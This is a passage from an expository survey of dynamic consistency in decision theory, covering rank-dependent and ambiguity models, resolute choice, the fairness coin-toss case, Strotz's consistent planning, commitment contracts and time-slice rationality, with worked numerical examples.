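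Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, ask when people whose weights change with news get the same answer by evaluating in stages as by valuing everything at once. For the answers to match, every result on one branch must be at least as good as every result on the other. The person must also judge their prospects after bad news as though they had missed the best possible result, and after good news as though they had escaped the worst. Stomper and Vierø regard these conditions as so restrictive that they amount to an impossibility result. This matters in finance, where analysts routinely value options by working backwards through a tree.

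*Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) examines the same difficulty for artificial agents that know nothing about the odds. One well-known rule for such agents values a bet at a weighted average of its best and worst possible results. Suppose a bet pays 100 in one of three states and nothing in the other two, and the agent gives the best and worst results equal weight. Valued at once, the bet is worth 50. If the agent will first learn whether a particular one of the losing states has occurred, the bet will be worth either 0 or 50 after the news, so its staged value is 25.

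### Unknown odds and rectangular sets

Multiple priors come out best in Sarin and Wakker's table, but only if the set of probability distributions has a shape that Epstein and Schneider (2003) called rectangular. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, explain this shape for news that reveals which of two events has happened. The set must contain every distribution that combines a possible probability for the first event, a possible distribution after that event, and a possible distribution after the other one.

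In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are green or black in an unknown proportion. A cautious person values a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn by its lowest possible chance of winning. After the draw, they will learn only whether the ball is black.

| The bet wins on | Lowest chance before the news | Lowest chance if the ball is not black | Lowest chance before the news, rectangular set |
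|---|---|---|---|
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green or black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before learning anything about the ball drawn, the person prefers a bet on green or black to a bet on red or black. If they then learn that the ball is not black, the choice is between green and red. The chance of red is now between 1/3 (if the urn has no black balls) and 1 (if it has no green ones), while the chance of green could be zero, so the person switches to red.

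The original set isn't rectangular, because the chance of black determines the chance of red given that the ball isn't black. To make it rectangular, we have to allow any chance of black from 0 to 2/3 to be combined with any chance of red, given that the ball isn't black, from 1/3 to 1. The last column uses this larger set, and the person now prefers red or black from the start. But the larger set also allows red to be certain, so a bet on green or black is worth nothing to this person, even though they know that 60 of the 90 balls would win it.

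No other rectangular set avoids the problem. The chance of red is the chance that the ball isn't black times the chance that it's red given that it isn't black. In a rectangular set these two numbers vary independently, so their product can stay at 1/3 only if neither varies. The person therefore has to give up either the known 1/3 chance of red or their uncertainty about the other colours.

Savochkin and colleagues studied the main alternative to multiple priors, the smooth ambiguity model, which averages over the possible distributions while penalising variation between them. They found that sequential consistency restricts this model even more. Unless one of the stages has no unknown odds, the person's aversion to unknown odds must stay the same when every payoff rises by the same amount, and their beliefs must meet a further condition.

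### What it costs to care about stages

A player with Tversky and Kahneman's weights would value a 20% chance of 4,000 at 1,040 in a single draw and at 708 in the two stages of the game. If they instead had to survive five rounds, with about a 72% chance of surviving each, they would value it at only about 200, so a player like this dislikes learning the result in small steps.

Other ways of dividing a gamble into stages make it more attractive. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,440 to the player in one draw. If the player instead has a 60% chance of winning in a first draw and, after losing, a 50% chance in a second, the overall chance is still 80%, but the gamble is worth about 2,780. A lottery organiser could therefore charge this player more by adding consolation draws, without paying out more on average.

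The player may even prefer a smaller prize with the same chance of winning. They value a 20% chance of 3,000 in one draw at 780, but a 20% chance of 4,000 in two stages at only 708. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework with an Application to Consumption-Savings*, show that such cases are hard to avoid. Expected utility follows from their versions of consistency over time and of the principle that better chances of better lives are preferable, together with some less important axioms. In that paper they keep the principle and weaken consistency.

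Unlike the sophisticated player, the staged player has no reason to pay the host to delay the announcement about survival until after the choice. A delayed announcement would still divide the gamble into two stages, and the player's best plan would still be worth 870. But they would pay up to 170 for the host to reveal nothing until the end, since the gamble would then be a single draw worth 1,040.

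How serious this is depends on what counts as a stage. If the player hears only the final result, "a 25% chance of an 80% chance" and "a 20% chance" describe the same experience. A player who values them differently is responding to the wording, and a dealer could sell the player a ticket under one description and buy it back for less under the other. In Bowling and colleagues' framework, histories consist of observations and actions, so a change of wording alone doesn't change the history. Staged evaluation makes sense there only if the agent observes something between the stages.

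The best defence of caring about stages is that people have to live through the time between them. The student in France who doesn't know his result may have a worse month than one who does. An expected utility maximiser can account for this by assigning a lower utility to a holiday spent waiting for news, so this alone is no reason to reject independence. Dread that grows in proportion to the chance of failing is also compatible with independence, because it has the same effect as making failure worse by a fixed amount. Expected utility theory fails only if the dread is out of proportion to that chance, for example if a 1% chance of failing spoils the holiday almost as much as a 50% chance. Many people worry in this way, so the defence is a good one for exam results, though it is much weaker for a game whose two draws are a minute apart.

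Another problem is how strongly people in these models prefer to learn early. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) discusses a version of Kreps and Porteus's model that is common in finance. Critics have calculated that, under standard assumptions, people in this model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn early about risks they could do nothing about. In an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer, about 40% of participants didn't care when they learned, and the amounts participants would pay for early news were negatively correlated with the model's predictions.

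### Planning only for news one expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that economists often see inconsistency where there is none, because they assume that people expect exactly the news that appears in the economist's decision tree. Hill's example is an investor considering a company that is testing a drug. She has good evidence of a one-third chance that the drug performs regularly, but doesn't know how the remaining chance divides between good and bad performance. The probabilities match those in Ellsberg's urn, with regular as red, good as green and bad as black.

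The investor prefers a bet on "good or bad" to one on "regular or bad", but would prefer a bet on "regular" to one on "good" if she learned that performance was not bad. The usual argument treats her first preference as a plan for what to choose after getting that news. But she may have thought that the company would publish either full results or nothing. If she mostly expected to hear nothing, her first preference was mainly a plan for that case, and she would still have that preference if she heard nothing.

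Hill therefore requires consistency only across the messages that the investor thinks she might receive. If one bet is at least as good as another after every such message, it must be at least as good now, and if it is also strictly better after any of them, it must be strictly better now. Hill supposes that the investor has a two-thirds chance of hearing nothing and might otherwise learn whether performance is bad. Her later preferences between the bets differ from message to message, so the requirement allows her either preference now. Hill constructs a set of probabilities that gives her Ellsberg's preferences and meets the requirement. But in that set the chance of regular performance ranges from 5/18 to 17/36, although her evidence put it at 1/3.

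Hill similarly argues that an investor who satisfies this kind of consistency refuses free information only when it would replace something else she expected to learn. Suppose she expects to find out whether performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She has no reason to refuse if she will then learn both, but she may refuse if she will learn only whether it is bad.

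Hill's argument is convincing against anyone who infers from a person's answers about single draws that the person would break their plans. Sequential consistency, once corrected, is similarly limited, since it applies only to histories that have a positive probability under the gamble. Hill's argument is less convincing when people know what they might learn. Hill proves that an investor who is certain to hear either "bad" or "not bad", and nothing else, must have a rectangular set and so can't have Ellsberg's preferences.

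Suppose someone in charge of the urn promises to reveal only whether the ball is black. A person with Ellsberg's preferences would have to give up either the known chance of red or their uncertainty about green and black, although the promise contains no information about the balls. Hill accepts that a decision to seek information can change present beliefs in this way, because it changes what people expect to believe later. That may be reasonable for a company's results, where the choice of what to publish can itself be a clue, but it is hard to accept for an urn. The argument also doesn't help someone who wants to plan on the gamble in the 3,000 and 4,000 game and then take the sure 3,000, because they know from the start that they will learn whether they have survived.

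## Letting unrealised risks count

In the 3,000 and 4,000 game, staged evaluation makes the player's plan match their later choice by changing the plan. A player can instead change the choice to match the plan, gambling after surviving the earlier risk even though they would have taken the sure 3,000 without it. This violates sequential consistency, because the choice depends on something that could have happened but didn't. Defenders of such players argue that the choice should depend on it.

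### Keeping the escaped risk in the calculation

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that people who violate independence never valued the branches of a gamble separately, so we have no reason to expect them to start once one branch has been ruled out. In his view, an escaped risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it still affects their preferences, much as lunch affects what someone wants for dinner.

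Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out the calculation. Let V be the value a person gives to whole gambles. After escaping a chance p of outcome x, they value a continuation Z at

V(x with probability p, Z with probability 1 − p).

The escaped branch stays in the calculation at its original probability. In the game, that branch is a 75% chance of winning nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, a player who has survived therefore compares the same values as beforehand, 870 for the sure 3,000 and 1,040 for the gamble, and gambles as planned. This chooser keeps to their plan in any decision tree for the same reason. At a later point they rank whole gambles exactly as they did at the start, though some are no longer available. Their favourite still is, because they have been following the plan that leads to it.

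The player's choice depends on the size of the escaped risk. With the same weights, a player who has escaped a 5% risk of getting nothing takes the 3,000, which is valued at about 2,380 against 2,300 for the gamble. After escaping a 10% risk, the player gambles, because the gamble is valued at about 2,190 and the 3,000 at about 2,135.

The later choice can also depend on what the person missed. Suppose someone with Allais's preferences learns that their ticket is among the first 34, and can choose between $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. On Machina's account, they take the safe money if the other tickets would have paid $2,400, and gamble if those tickets would have paid nothing. Gul and Lantto interpret this as the idea that elation or disappointment at missing the other branch can affect the later choice.

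### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute chooser also gambles after surviving, and Lotito considers the two models substantially equivalent. But Machina's player prefers the gamble when the time comes, because their preferences take the escaped risk into account, while McClennen's player would rather have the 3,000 if the choice were a fresh one, and gambles because they resolved to. Machina therefore has to show that an escaped risk is worth caring about, whereas McClennen has to show that it makes sense to carry out a plan you would no longer choose.

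McClennen's defence is practical. In an example that Lotito works through, a person can enter a lottery with the odds of Allais's tickets or accept a side offer. The side offer pays $2,401 if their ticket is among the first 34 and $1 otherwise. If they enter the lottery, they choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500 if their ticket is among the first 34, and get nothing if it isn't. Before the draw, they like a 33% chance of $2,500 best, the side offer second, and a 34% chance of $2,400 least.

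| Chooser | First choice | If the ticket is among the first 34 | What they get, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enter | Take $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Side offer | No further choice | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Enter | Gamble | 33% chance of $2,500 |

The naive chooser ends up a dollar worse off than if they had taken the side offer, whichever ticket is drawn. The sophisticated chooser avoids that loss, but only the resolute chooser gets the gamble that all three liked best.

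This is a good reason to want to be resolute before the draw, but it is less clear why anyone should stay resolute afterwards, when they would rather have the $2,400. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the answer depends on what the person ultimately wants.

If they want the best of the gambles open to them now, they should take the safe money, and nobody can fault them for dropping the plan. If they instead want to satisfy their preferences among the gambles open at the start, as Machina seems to think, they should keep to the plan. They wouldn't be obeying a past self, because even after surviving, the player in the 3,000 and 4,000 game still prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 when asked about the game as a whole. But the paper finds this second view intuitively implausible.

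A third possibility is that the player wants only the money and sees gambles just as ways of getting it. The paper compares this person to a Cookie Monster that cares only about how many cookies it eats. The monster could reasonably keep 40 cookies or stake them on a coin toss for 100, though staking 99 would be odd. If both of the player's options are likewise reasonable, preferring the sure 3,000 is only a leaning, and the player can go against it without being irrational. They have a good reason to do so if it saves them from paying a dealer to bind them to the gamble.

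This answers the objection that resolute choice is irrational, but it doesn't give the player much reason to be resolute. When no dealer charges a fee, taking the 3,000 is just as reasonable as gambling. Even when a dealer does, the player can refuse to pay and then take the 3,000, as the paper acknowledges.

### The mother and the coin toss

The best argument for letting an unrealised past count is based on fairness. It goes back to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. In Machina's version, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving it to one of them.

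Independence rules this preference out. Suppose the mother would very slightly rather Abigail had the treat. If each option is mixed with an even chance that Abigail gets it, independence requires the mother to prefer giving Abigail the treat outright to tossing the coin, but she still prefers the toss.

The coin lands heads, which means Abigail should get the treat. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would prefer another toss to giving the treat to either child. She would have the same reason to toss again after that, so neither child would ever get it. Instead, she gives it to Abigail.

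In doing so she violates sequential consistency. If the coin that came up heads had two heads, giving Abigail the treat is no fairer than giving it to her without a toss, and the mother would rather toss an ordinary coin. If the coin was ordinary, she would rather honour the result. The history is the same in both cases because the coin came up heads, but her ranking of the continuations depends on whether it could have landed tails.

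She isn't indifferent to a second toss, because it would change the overall chances. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that if she tosses again only after heads, Abigail has to win twice. Her chance is then a quarter, and Benjamin's is three quarters. They suggest that the mother's preference makes sense if half a chance of a good is worth more than half the good. For illustration, let a chance p of the treat be worth √p to a child:

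| Plan | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Toss once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Toss again after heads only | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |

The second toss is unfair only if the mother would have honoured tails. If she would have tossed again either way, each child would still have an even chance. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another reason against tossing again that doesn't depend on what she would have done, namely that once Abigail has won, the treat is hers and Benjamin has no claim to it.

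### Why the mother need not change her mind

Honouring the toss is easy when the mother doesn't mind who gets the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson test their account on a harder case with three people. To put their case in terms of the same family, suppose the mother can either give the treat to a third child, Clara, or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin. The winner of the toss would get slightly less than Clara would have got.

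Before the toss, the mother prefers to give two children a chance. Afterwards, however the coin has landed, she would rather give Clara a full treat than give the winner a slightly smaller one. A naive mother therefore tosses the coin and then gives the treat to Clara. A sophisticated mother foresees this and gives it to Clara at once. It seems that nobody who cares about fair chances can act on that concern unless they can bind themselves in advance.

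Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people often use coins to treat each other fairly. They argue that a real chance is good for a child in itself, so even the loser has gained something from the toss. If the mother gives the treat to Clara after all, she takes that benefit away from both of the others. Honouring the toss is therefore also the best choice at that moment. She foresees this, so her plan and her later choice agree.

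A coin toss gives a child a real chance only if the mother will act on the result. If she ignores the coin in favour of Clara, the toss gave Abigail and Benjamin no real chance. A critic might object that nothing she does after the coin lands can affect what chances the children had, but her choice partly determines whether those chances were real. This gives her a reason to care about the toss that doesn't depend on loyalty to an old plan.

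The example also weakens the objection that people who violate independence will pay to avoid information. The mother has to decide which child gets the treat on heads before she sees how the coin has landed. Once she knows the result, she can't use that toss to give them equal chances, so she has a good reason not to look.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, describe a similar case. A random device offers one player either a whole pie or nothing, with equal probability, and offers the rest to a second player. The first player can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A player offered nothing may still accept because they had an equal chance of getting everything. Trautmann and Wakker regard this as a convincing application of Machina's idea, but they expect many people to judge the process before the draw and only the result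 afterwards. Such people may agree to a draw and then resent the outcome. Firms can use contracts to hold people to a fair process, for example when only one member of a team can have the most attractive project.

### Why gambles are different

Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to Allais's preferences. People usually explain these preferences by a wish to avoid risk or regret, and someone who knows that their ticket is among the first 34 can avoid both by taking the safe money, whatever the other tickets would have paid. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that this person should plan to take the safe money and then take it, even if they would choose the riskier gamble when a single draw settled everything. Someone who does this gives up reduction, as the staged player does, but keeps consequentialism.

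The same reasoning applies to the 3,000 and 4,000 game. A player who likes certainty can have it after surviving, and by taking it gives up only the completion of a plan. The game has no counterpart to the mother's other child, who was promised a fair chance and would be worse off if she ignored the past. Machina could reply that the player cares about the odds of the whole game, in which 3,000 was never certain. That position is consistent, but it requires the player to give up a certainty they value for the sake of odds that no longer describe anything that can happen.

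### How far back to look

If unrealised risks count, a person's choice today may depend on everything that might have happened to them but didn't. In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) calls this a drawback of resolute choice because it makes decisions intractable. Machina accepts the point in principle, but suggests that we can ignore long-past risks whose effects have faded.

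But small risks can add up. Suppose the player escaped a 5% risk of losing everything yesterday and another this morning. If they count only this morning's, they should take the 3,000. If they count both, the total risk was 9.75% and they should gamble. The theory doesn't determine when the game began, and moving the start back by a day reverses the choice.

Forgotten risks raise a further problem. If a past risk matters because of how it felt, it may stop mattering once the person has forgotten it, so a poor memory can remove their reason to keep to a plan. If it matters because it was part of the original gamble, it still counts after they have forgotten it, even though they can no longer take it into account. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, judges rules of behaviour by whether people ought to follow them, whether they can,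 and whether the calculations are manageable. Resolute choice does well by the first standard and badly by the other two.

The mother's task is easier because she needs to remember only the toss that decided who got this treat, and the children will remind her of it.

Wakker raises a less obvious difficulty, which is that a person may also have to consider what they would have chosen on a branch they never reached. Suppose a coin toss sends someone into one of two rooms. In either room, they can take $40 or an even chance of $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's full model, the possible combinations have these values:

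| | Would have taken $40 in the other room | Would have gambled in the other room |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $40 in this room | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Gambles in this room | 23.9 | 24.2 |

The person should make the same choice between the $40 and the gamble that they would have made in the other room. But they will never enter that room, so they have to decide which choice to assume they would have made there.

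The usual answer is to assume whatever their original plan specified. Wakker shows that this can make the choice depend on an irrelevant option. If the first room also offered an even chance of $112, the best plan would be to take that gamble there and to gamble for $100 in the other room. If the $112 option is then removed, someone who keeps the plan for the other room fixed gambles for $100 in the first room, whereas someone who plans afresh for both rooms takes the $40. Wakker recommends planning afresh and adds that anyone who dislikes the result should question resolute choice itself.

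### Gul and Lantto's compromise

Gul and Lantto's weaker requirement, weak consequentialism, lets an escaped risk matter only if that risk has changed what the person can get. If the person can still have the gamble that was best at the start, they have no reason to be disappointed. If they also have no new options, they have no reason to be elated, so that gamble should still be acceptable.

It does not restrict a player who has survived the 75% risk. A sure 3,000 was not available at the start, so the player's opportunities have changed, and the player may gamble as planned.

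But it does rule out some of the choices that Machina's approach permits. Suppose a player can take an 80% chance of 4,000 straight away or toss a coin. On tails they get 2,440, and on heads they choose between 2,440 and the same 80% chance of 4,000. These two options are equally good by Tversky and Kahneman's weights, so weak consequentialism allows the player to choose either after heads. If the player still counts the tails branch, however, gambling after heads gives them a 40% chance of 4,000 and a 50% chance of 2,440. The 4,000 gets a weight of 0.37 and the 2,440 gets 0.71 − 0.37 = 0.34, for a total of about 2,310. The player then insists on the sure 2,440, although they neither won nor lost anything on the toss.

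Gul and Lantto prove that, for people who keep to their best plan and meet some mild conditions, weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness, and also to being able to combine equally good plans branch by branch. In their example, two of the best plans for getting to work are to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must then be just as good. This lets people decide separately what to do in each kind of weather.

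The mother fails this test. "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" and "Benjamin on heads, Abigail on tails" are equally good plans, but if she combines the first half of one with the second half of the other, Abigail gets the treat either way. She also violates weak consequentialism directly. Tossing a coin was her best option at the start, and after heads she still has the same options: toss, give the treat to Abigail or give it to Benjamin. A second toss should therefore be acceptable.

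Gul and Lantto set the mother's case aside in a footnote, saying that it concerns fairness in dividing indivisible prizes and is perhaps less relevant to rational behaviour under uncertainty. Their compromise therefore rules out her refusal to toss again but lets a risk that a gambler has escaped affect the gambler's choice, even though the reasons for counting such a risk are strong in her case and fairly weak in the gambler's.

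### Writing the toss into the outcome

A defender of independence can say that the mother's outcomes need a fuller description. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat outright", and a better one. The toss then mixes two fair outcomes, and preferring that mixture to an unfair gift is not odd. Bradley and Stefánsson don't choose between the two descriptions. The mother violates consequentialism if outcomes include only who gets the treat, but she satisfies it, at least formally, if they also include the toss. Either way, she keeps to her plan, so nobody can use inconsistency to show that her concern for fairness is irrational.

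Under the fuller description, independence applies to some impossible gambles. It covers every mixture of outcomes, including a 100% chance that Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss with Benjamin, but Benjamin might have won a fair toss. The comparison with a two-headed coin, which showed that the mother violates sequential consistency, is also no longer possible, because heads can't be certain if the history includes the fairness of the toss. She no longer violates independence, but only because it now requires a comparison that she could never face.

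If outcomes could be described without any limit, independence would rule nothing out. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* considers the extreme case, in which each outcome includes the entire gamble it came from. Almost every outcome would then be unique, which would also make it hard to say anything general about how people should choose. The paper favours limits on such descriptions but leaves open where they should lie.

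One reasonable limit is to include in the description of an outcome only what matters to someone about the result itself. Fairness counts, because Benjamin can accept losing a fair toss but has a complaint if his mother simply picks his sister. An escaped risk of losing money often doesn't count. Someone can have Allais's preferences while caring only about the amount of money in the outcome, and adding the lost chance to the description would misrepresent what they want. With this limit, independence still forbids that person's choices but allows the mother's, so her example is a weaker objection to independence than it first appears.

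## Accepting changes of mind and planning around them

Staged evaluation and Machina's approach both remove the conflict between what the player in the 3,000 and 4,000 game wants before and after surviving. A player can instead keep both preferences and plan around the conflict. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, defended this response for people whose wishes change over time. He saw nothing plainly irrational in a conflict between present and later wishes, as long as the person takes it into account.

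### Working back from the last choice

Strotz's consistent planner looks for the best plan among those they will actually follow. The search runs backwards:

1. At each last choice point, the planner predicts which option they will prefer on getting there.
2. They discard every plan that has them choose anything else at that point.
3. They move back one choice point, predict what they will prefer there among the plans that are left, and repeat this until they reach the present.
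4. They adopt the remaining plan that they now like best.

Someone with a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1 can have $100 on day 100 or $110 on day 101. They predict that they will take the $100 on day 100, so they discard the plan to wait. Only one plan is left, so foresight doesn't change the outcome. But if a bank offers today to replace both options with $105 on day 101, with no way to get the money sooner, they can compare that offer with the $100 they would otherwise take.

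Similarly, suppose a dealer offers to buy the player's ticket for the 3,000 and 4,000 game for 900 before the first stage. The player predicts that they would take the 3,000 after surviving, and discards the plan to gamble. Valued from the start, with the decision weights used earlier for the game, the options are these:

| | Best plan, if they could follow it | What they will do without the offer | The offer |
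|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Wait for $110: 99 | Take $100: 90 | $105 on day 101: 94.50 |
| Game | Gamble: 1,040 | Take 3,000: 870 | Sure 900: 900 |

A naive chooser turns down both offers, expecting to get what is in the first column, but ends up with what is in the second. A consistent planner accepts both offers.

A staged player also works backwards, but replaces the later gamble with a sure amount and so values the plan to gamble at 708. The consistent planner works backwards only to predict what they will do. They still value the plan to gamble at 1,040, and regret that they can't rely on themselves to carry it out. Their ranking of plans therefore violates sequential consistency, even though they always follow the plan they adopt.

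### A separate agent at each choice point

Karni and Safra (1988), in *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, applied Strotz's idea to people who violate independence. They treat a person as a team of agents, one at each choice point. All the agents have the same preferences over gambles, but each acts in its own interest, given what the others will do. A behaviourally consistent person never adopts a plan that they know they will abandon.

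Karni and Safra used this to predict bidding in an auction for a lottery ticket. The price rises in steps, and anyone who withdraws can't return. A bidder who stays in faces a gamble, since they may buy the ticket at one of several prices or not at all. If their preferences satisfy betweenness, they should stay until the price reaches what the ticket is worth to them. Until then, every purchase they might make is at least as good as not buying, and under betweenness so is any mixture of those purchases with not buying. The ticket therefore goes to the bidder who values it most. But some people prefer a mixture of two equally good gambles to either one. They may withdraw at a price that differs from what the ticket is worth to them, so someone who values it less may win.

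Karni and Safra showed in a companion paper, *Dynamic consistency, revelations in auctions and the structure of preferences* (1989), that bidding in such auctions is dynamically consistent exactly when bidders maximise expected utility. Consistent planning thus makes definite predictions about bidders who would abandon their initially preferred plan during the auction.

### Reading foresight from a ranking of trees

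Describing one person as a team of players is awkward. It also relies on the person's beliefs about their later choices, which nobody can observe or infer from how the person ranks ordinary gambles. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, solved this problem by asking how the person initially ranks whole decision trees, including trees that leave some choices open.

Suppose the player can have one of three tickets for the two-stage game. The first commits them to taking the 3,000 if they survive the first stage, the second commits them to the gamble, and the third leaves the choice open. A consistent planner prefers the second ticket to the first but finds the third only as good as the first, which shows that they expect to take the 3,000 if the choice is left open. A naive player finds the third ticket as good as the second.

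Siniscalchi proves that a person values every tree at exactly what the consistent planner's solution is worth if and only if their complete and transitive rankings meet three conditions:

- Removing a later option that they will then reject makes no difference to them now.
- If they will be indifferent between some later options, they value the tree as though they could already commit to any of those options.
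- Removing an option at the first choice makes no difference if they already like the others better.

Under some further conditions, the initial ranking also reveals the later preferences. An experimenter could let survivors choose between the gamble and a sure amount, and vary that amount. The player would find the open ticket as good as a commitment to the gamble if the amount were below 2,440, and as good as a commitment to the sure amount if it were above. So the player expects to find the gamble and a sure 2,440 equally good after surviving. They could be wrong about that, and Siniscalchi acknowledges that inferring what people will prefer from what they expect to prefer requires a separate assumption.

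The main attraction of this approach is that the theorem puts almost no restrictions on how people rank gambles. A cautious person with Ellsberg's preferences no longer has to give up either the known chance of red or their uncertainty about green and black when planning for news about whether the ball is black. In Siniscalchi's example, adapted to the urn of red, green and black balls, one bet pays the full prize on black and otherwise lets the person bet on red or green after hearing that the ball isn't black. The other pays the full prize on black and half the prize on the other colours. Judged by its lowest expected payout, the first bet is worth two thirds of the prize if the person goes on to pick green, but only a third if they pick red. The second is worth half the prize. The person knows they would pick red, so they take the second bet.

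### What happens when two options tie

Suppose the sure amount after surviving is 2,440 instead of 3,000, so that a survivor is indifferent between taking it and gambling. Strotz's rule, expressed in the second of Siniscalchi's conditions, breaks such ties in favour of the earlier preference. The player can then count on gambling, and the game is worth 1,040 to them. If the sure amount rises by 1, to 2,441, a survivor will take it, and the game is worth only about 708, roughly a third less.

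This jump could be avoided by requiring that ties never matter, so that if two options will be equally good later, committing to either is equally good now. The player would then have to value the plan to take 2,440 and the plan to gamble equally from the start. The same would hold for any later gamble and its sure equivalent, which would turn the consistent planner into a staged player. Siniscalchi proves that, under mild conditions, this stronger requirement implies dynamic consistency and can rule out Ellsberg's preferences. Accepting changes of mind therefore means accepting that a tiny change in one prize can make the value of a plan jump.

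### Paying for fewer options

The planner with a β of 0.9 would pay up to $9 today to guarantee waiting for the $110, because they value that plan at $99 and otherwise expect an outcome they value at $90. Strotz noticed people making similar payments in ordinary life, such as by accepting low returns on savings plans. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

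He thought the real puzzle was why people don't do this more often, and his answer was uncertainty. Suppose an emergency on day 100 might make the $100 worth $150 to the planner. Commitment gains them $10 if there is no emergency and loses them $40 if there is. If the chance of an emergency is more than one in five, they should not commit, however well they foresee their own impatience.

Field experiments suggest that many people who buy commitment choose badly. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people a savings account that let them choose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for not keeping to it. The account greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they defaulted because the penalties they chose were too low to overcome their self-control problems.

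The $100 and $110 example shows how this can happen. Someone who thinks their β is 0.9 expects a $5 penalty for taking the early money to make them wait, because the remaining $95 would be worth less to them than waiting, which they value at $99. If their β is really 0.8, waiting is worth only $88 to them, so they take the $100 and pay the penalty. They would have done better with no contract, or with a penalty above $12. In John's experiment, people who seemed more aware of their impatience were less likely to open an account or to default, and tended to choose higher penalties.

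Even the number of people who take up commitment contracts is hard to interpret. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts for going to the gym more often and contracts for going less often. About half of those who took up a contract for more visits also took up one for fewer, which has no obvious use for someone who wants help exercising more. Take-up also had little connection with how time-inconsistent people were or believed themselves to be, and information that made them more aware of the problem reduced demand. Demand should have risen if people took up the contracts mainly because they foresaw their own inconsistency. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left consumers worse off overall, and that a subsidy for each visit could have changed attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

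This makes take-up a poor measure of how many people follow the advice to use consistent planning, and it suggests that people go wrong at the method's first step, predicting their own later choices. It doesn't count against the advice itself.

### Rationality at a single time

Commitment raises the question of whose wishes should count. Siniscalchi argues that there is only one person, whose ranking at the start supports removing the tempting option, even if they will be unhappy about it later. Strotz, who was less sure, compared a person over time to brothers who share an estate. The eldest divides the income each year and then dies, so the next brother takes over. The current head of the family may want an irrevocable trust, but it isn't clear why an outsider should take his side against the others.

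In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden develops a similar thought into a theory of rationality. He argues that what a person ought to think at a given time doesn't depend directly on what they think at other times, and that their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses an imaginary teletransporter that scans and destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. If the Los Angeles copy learns something new, we can work out what she should believe without deciding whether she is the same person as the traveller. He concludes that rational requirements shouldn't refer to personal identity. He also argues that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

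The obvious worry about accepting changes of mind is raised by Hedden's example of Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day. Frank seems irrational, but physicists who disagree with each other at a conference do not. Hedden answers that the physicists have different evidence, while Frank keeps changing his mind on the same evidence.

That paper deals only with belief. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the view to series of choices. A later self decides only the later action, and should do what is best by its own standards even if the two selves' choices add up to a sure loss. The earlier self may bind the later one or plan around it, but its intention alone doesn't oblige the later self to follow through, just as my approval of a social norm doesn't oblige you to follow it. On this view, the naive player who pays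 a dealer to swap tickets and then pays to swap them back makes only one mistake. They pay the first fee because they mispredict what they will do after surviving.

Time-slice rationality undermines the principle that people ought to do what they planned, which is one of two principles that could support sequential consistency. It doesn't settle whether to accept the axiom itself, because the axiom compares gambles within a single ranking, which a person can hold at one time. Someone who agrees with Hedden could still think it unreasonable to rank plans for a history differently depending on what else might have happened.

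The main objection is that thinking takes time. Podgorski (2016) argues that norms of rationality can govern processes such as reasoning, not just a person's states at each moment. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that such norms may exist, but only as consequences of more basic norms about single times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that incomplete plans also require at least one norm that applies across time. For example, someone who has decided to spend August in Italy ought at some point to work out how to get there. This objection is strong for ordinary projects but weaker in the 3,000 and 4,000 game, because the player's plan to gamble has no details to fill in and the dispute is over whether to carry it out.

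### When foresight makes every later self worse off

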